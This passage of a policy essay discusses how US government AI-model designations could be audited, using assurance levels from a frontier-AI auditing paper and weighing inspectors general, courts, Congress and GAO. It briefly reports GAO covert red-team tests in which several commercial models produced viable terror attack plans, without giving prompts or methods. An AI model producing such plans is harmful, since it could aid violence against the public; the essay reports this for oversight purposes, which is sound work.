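An audit opinion based on interviews with officials deserves less confidence than one based on repeated tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit of a company deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's claims and examine the whole organisation.

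The paper treats the first level as the best of current practice and recommends it as a baseline. It suggests the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. That level requires more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. The third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

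A similar scale could work for designations. At the lowest level, auditors would read the agency's written findings and question its staff. At the next, they would receive the raw logs, repeat tests on their own computers, and read messages between the testers and political appointees. At the highest, they could rule out that the agency had altered a result or kept a model off the register. No auditor should claim the highest level for the NSA, which is much better at concealing its activities than any company. Auditors should state the level in their opinion, so that readers don't mistake a review of documents for an investigation.

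Much of the paper's advice on access also applies here. Auditors could read the most sensitive records on the agency's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, to avoid creating another store of secrets for hackers to attack. The agency should be able to correct factual errors in a draft but not change the conclusion. The paper also recommends attaching conditions to a finding so that it lapses when its assumptions no longer hold. For instance, a favourable opinion on the NSA's benchmark should lapse when the NSA replaces the benchmark.

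Governments are harder to audit in other ways. A company that refuses an auditor may lose customers or insurance, but an intelligence agency doesn't face that risk, so the auditor would need a legal right to the evidence. It would also need security clearances, which the executive branch grants. An administration could obstruct an audit for months by processing clearances slowly, so a law should also set a deadline for processing them.

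### Inspectors general, courts, committees and GAO

The United States already has several institutions that could examine a designation. None is a perfect fit.

| Body | Access to classified evidence | Ability to repeat tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Broad, inside its own department | With outside help | The president can dismiss the inspector |
| Court | Only in a case before it | None | Nobody sues over a missed model |
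| Congressional committee | Broad for the intelligence committees | None | Party politics, few technical staff |
| GAO | Considerable, with limits for intelligence agencies | Small scale so far | Slow, and cannot compel changes |
| Research centre | Broad, with its sponsor's consent | Good | Dependence on the sponsor |

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside federal departments who also report to Congress. They already conduct technical reviews of their agencies' information security, using published maturity levels that start at "ad hoc". CISA's *FY 2025 IG FISMA Metrics Evaluation Guide* (2025) gives them specific steps for judging each higher level and suggests attack simulations as possible evidence. An inspector could rate a designation process in the same way, and would presumably rate it "ad hoc" if its users describe its definition as "you know what I mean".

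An inspector general works within the department under examination. The Defense Secretary can cite national security to stop the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing intelligence matters, but must then explain the decision to Congress. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once, including the Pentagon's. Those dismissals may make an inspector general hesitate to report that officials punished a company the president dislikes.

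Judges are better protected, and they can examine secret evidence in private. But they mostly decide whether officials acted lawfully, not whether a score was accurate. Neither court that ruled on Anthropic's supply-chain label had to decide how good Claude was at hacking. A court also sees only the cases brought to it, so it cannot compare how the government treated one company with how it treated others that did not sue.

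Congressional committees can question officials, demand documents and cut budgets. They will be better able to do this from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses and the senators who received no public reply to their nine questions are in the majority. Maggie Hassan, who is expected to lead the Senate's homeland security committee, plans to devote one of its first hearings to AI safety, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). A hearing can force an official to explain a decision, but members of Congress are ill-equipped to check a test log and may be more interested in embarrassing or defending the president.

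GAO has most of the necessary qualities. It works for Congress, employs professional auditors and has experience of classified subjects. Its 2018 report on the security of weapon systems followed a 15-month audit that included interviews with NSA officials, CyberScoop reported. The auditors drew on the Pentagon's own tests. In one test, two people gained full control of a weapon system within a day. Some of the officials responsible believed their systems were secure and dismissed test results as unrealistic. An agency defending its designations would probably react in a similar way. GAO published these findings without naming the systems or describing their weaknesses (Federal Times' *Are Pentagon weapons systems vulnerable to cyberattacks?*). It also keeps a public list of its classified reports, many of which have an unclassified version, according to GAO's *Restricted Reports*.

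GAO has also audited 17 government assessments of the dangers AI poses to critical infrastructure and found that none measured both how much harm an event would cause and how likely it was (FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government’s AI risk assessments, watchdog says*). The Department of Homeland Security agreed to improve its guidance. GAO's review is the closest precedent for a designation audit, although the assessments covered whole sectors of the economy rather than particular models.

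In November 2026, GAO published the results of covert tests of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, showing that it can also test advanced models without revealing its methods. GAO consulted outside experts and concluded that the resulting attack plans were largely viable. The work examined companies' products, which a GAO official called a departure from the office's usual reviews of government, and the report made no recommendations to agencies.

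The tests also show how much GAO would have to improve before it could audit designations. GAO tested two platforms on one scenario and two others on a different one, and it accepted Anthropic's criticism that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the platforms (MeriTalk (2026)). Anthropic also objected that GAO had not measured what the investigators could have achieved without AI. A designation audit would depend on these comparisons, because part of its purpose is to find out whether officials treated equally dangerous models alike.

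GAO could borrow testers from a research centre that took no part in the designations, preferably one outside the Defense Department. Congress would first have to settle GAO's access. Executive Order 14409 gives GAO no role, as Hickok pointed out, though Congress can still ask it to investigate. Intelligence agencies have long resisted some GAO requests, so a law should specify that GAO may see the benchmark, the logs and the register.

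The law should also protect the auditor's right to publish. NIST ran a red-teaming exercise in 2024 but never published the finished report, reportedly because officials wanted to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*). A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. CAISI's reports have since met similar trouble. An auditor outside the executive branch is harder to silence, but the NSA would still have to check its drafts for secrets. To keep that check from becoming a veto, the law could let the auditor publish at least its overall conclusion after a deadline of perhaps 60 days.

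GAO's slow pace would still be a problem for individual developers. By the time GAO released its covert tests, OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which the company said refused the prompts that had produced unsafe answers. Calder could not wait a year to learn that the agency had misread Marlin's results, so it would still need its 14-day route to a new test. An annual audit could run afterwards without delaying any release, and might find that the agency had misread six other models' results in the same way.
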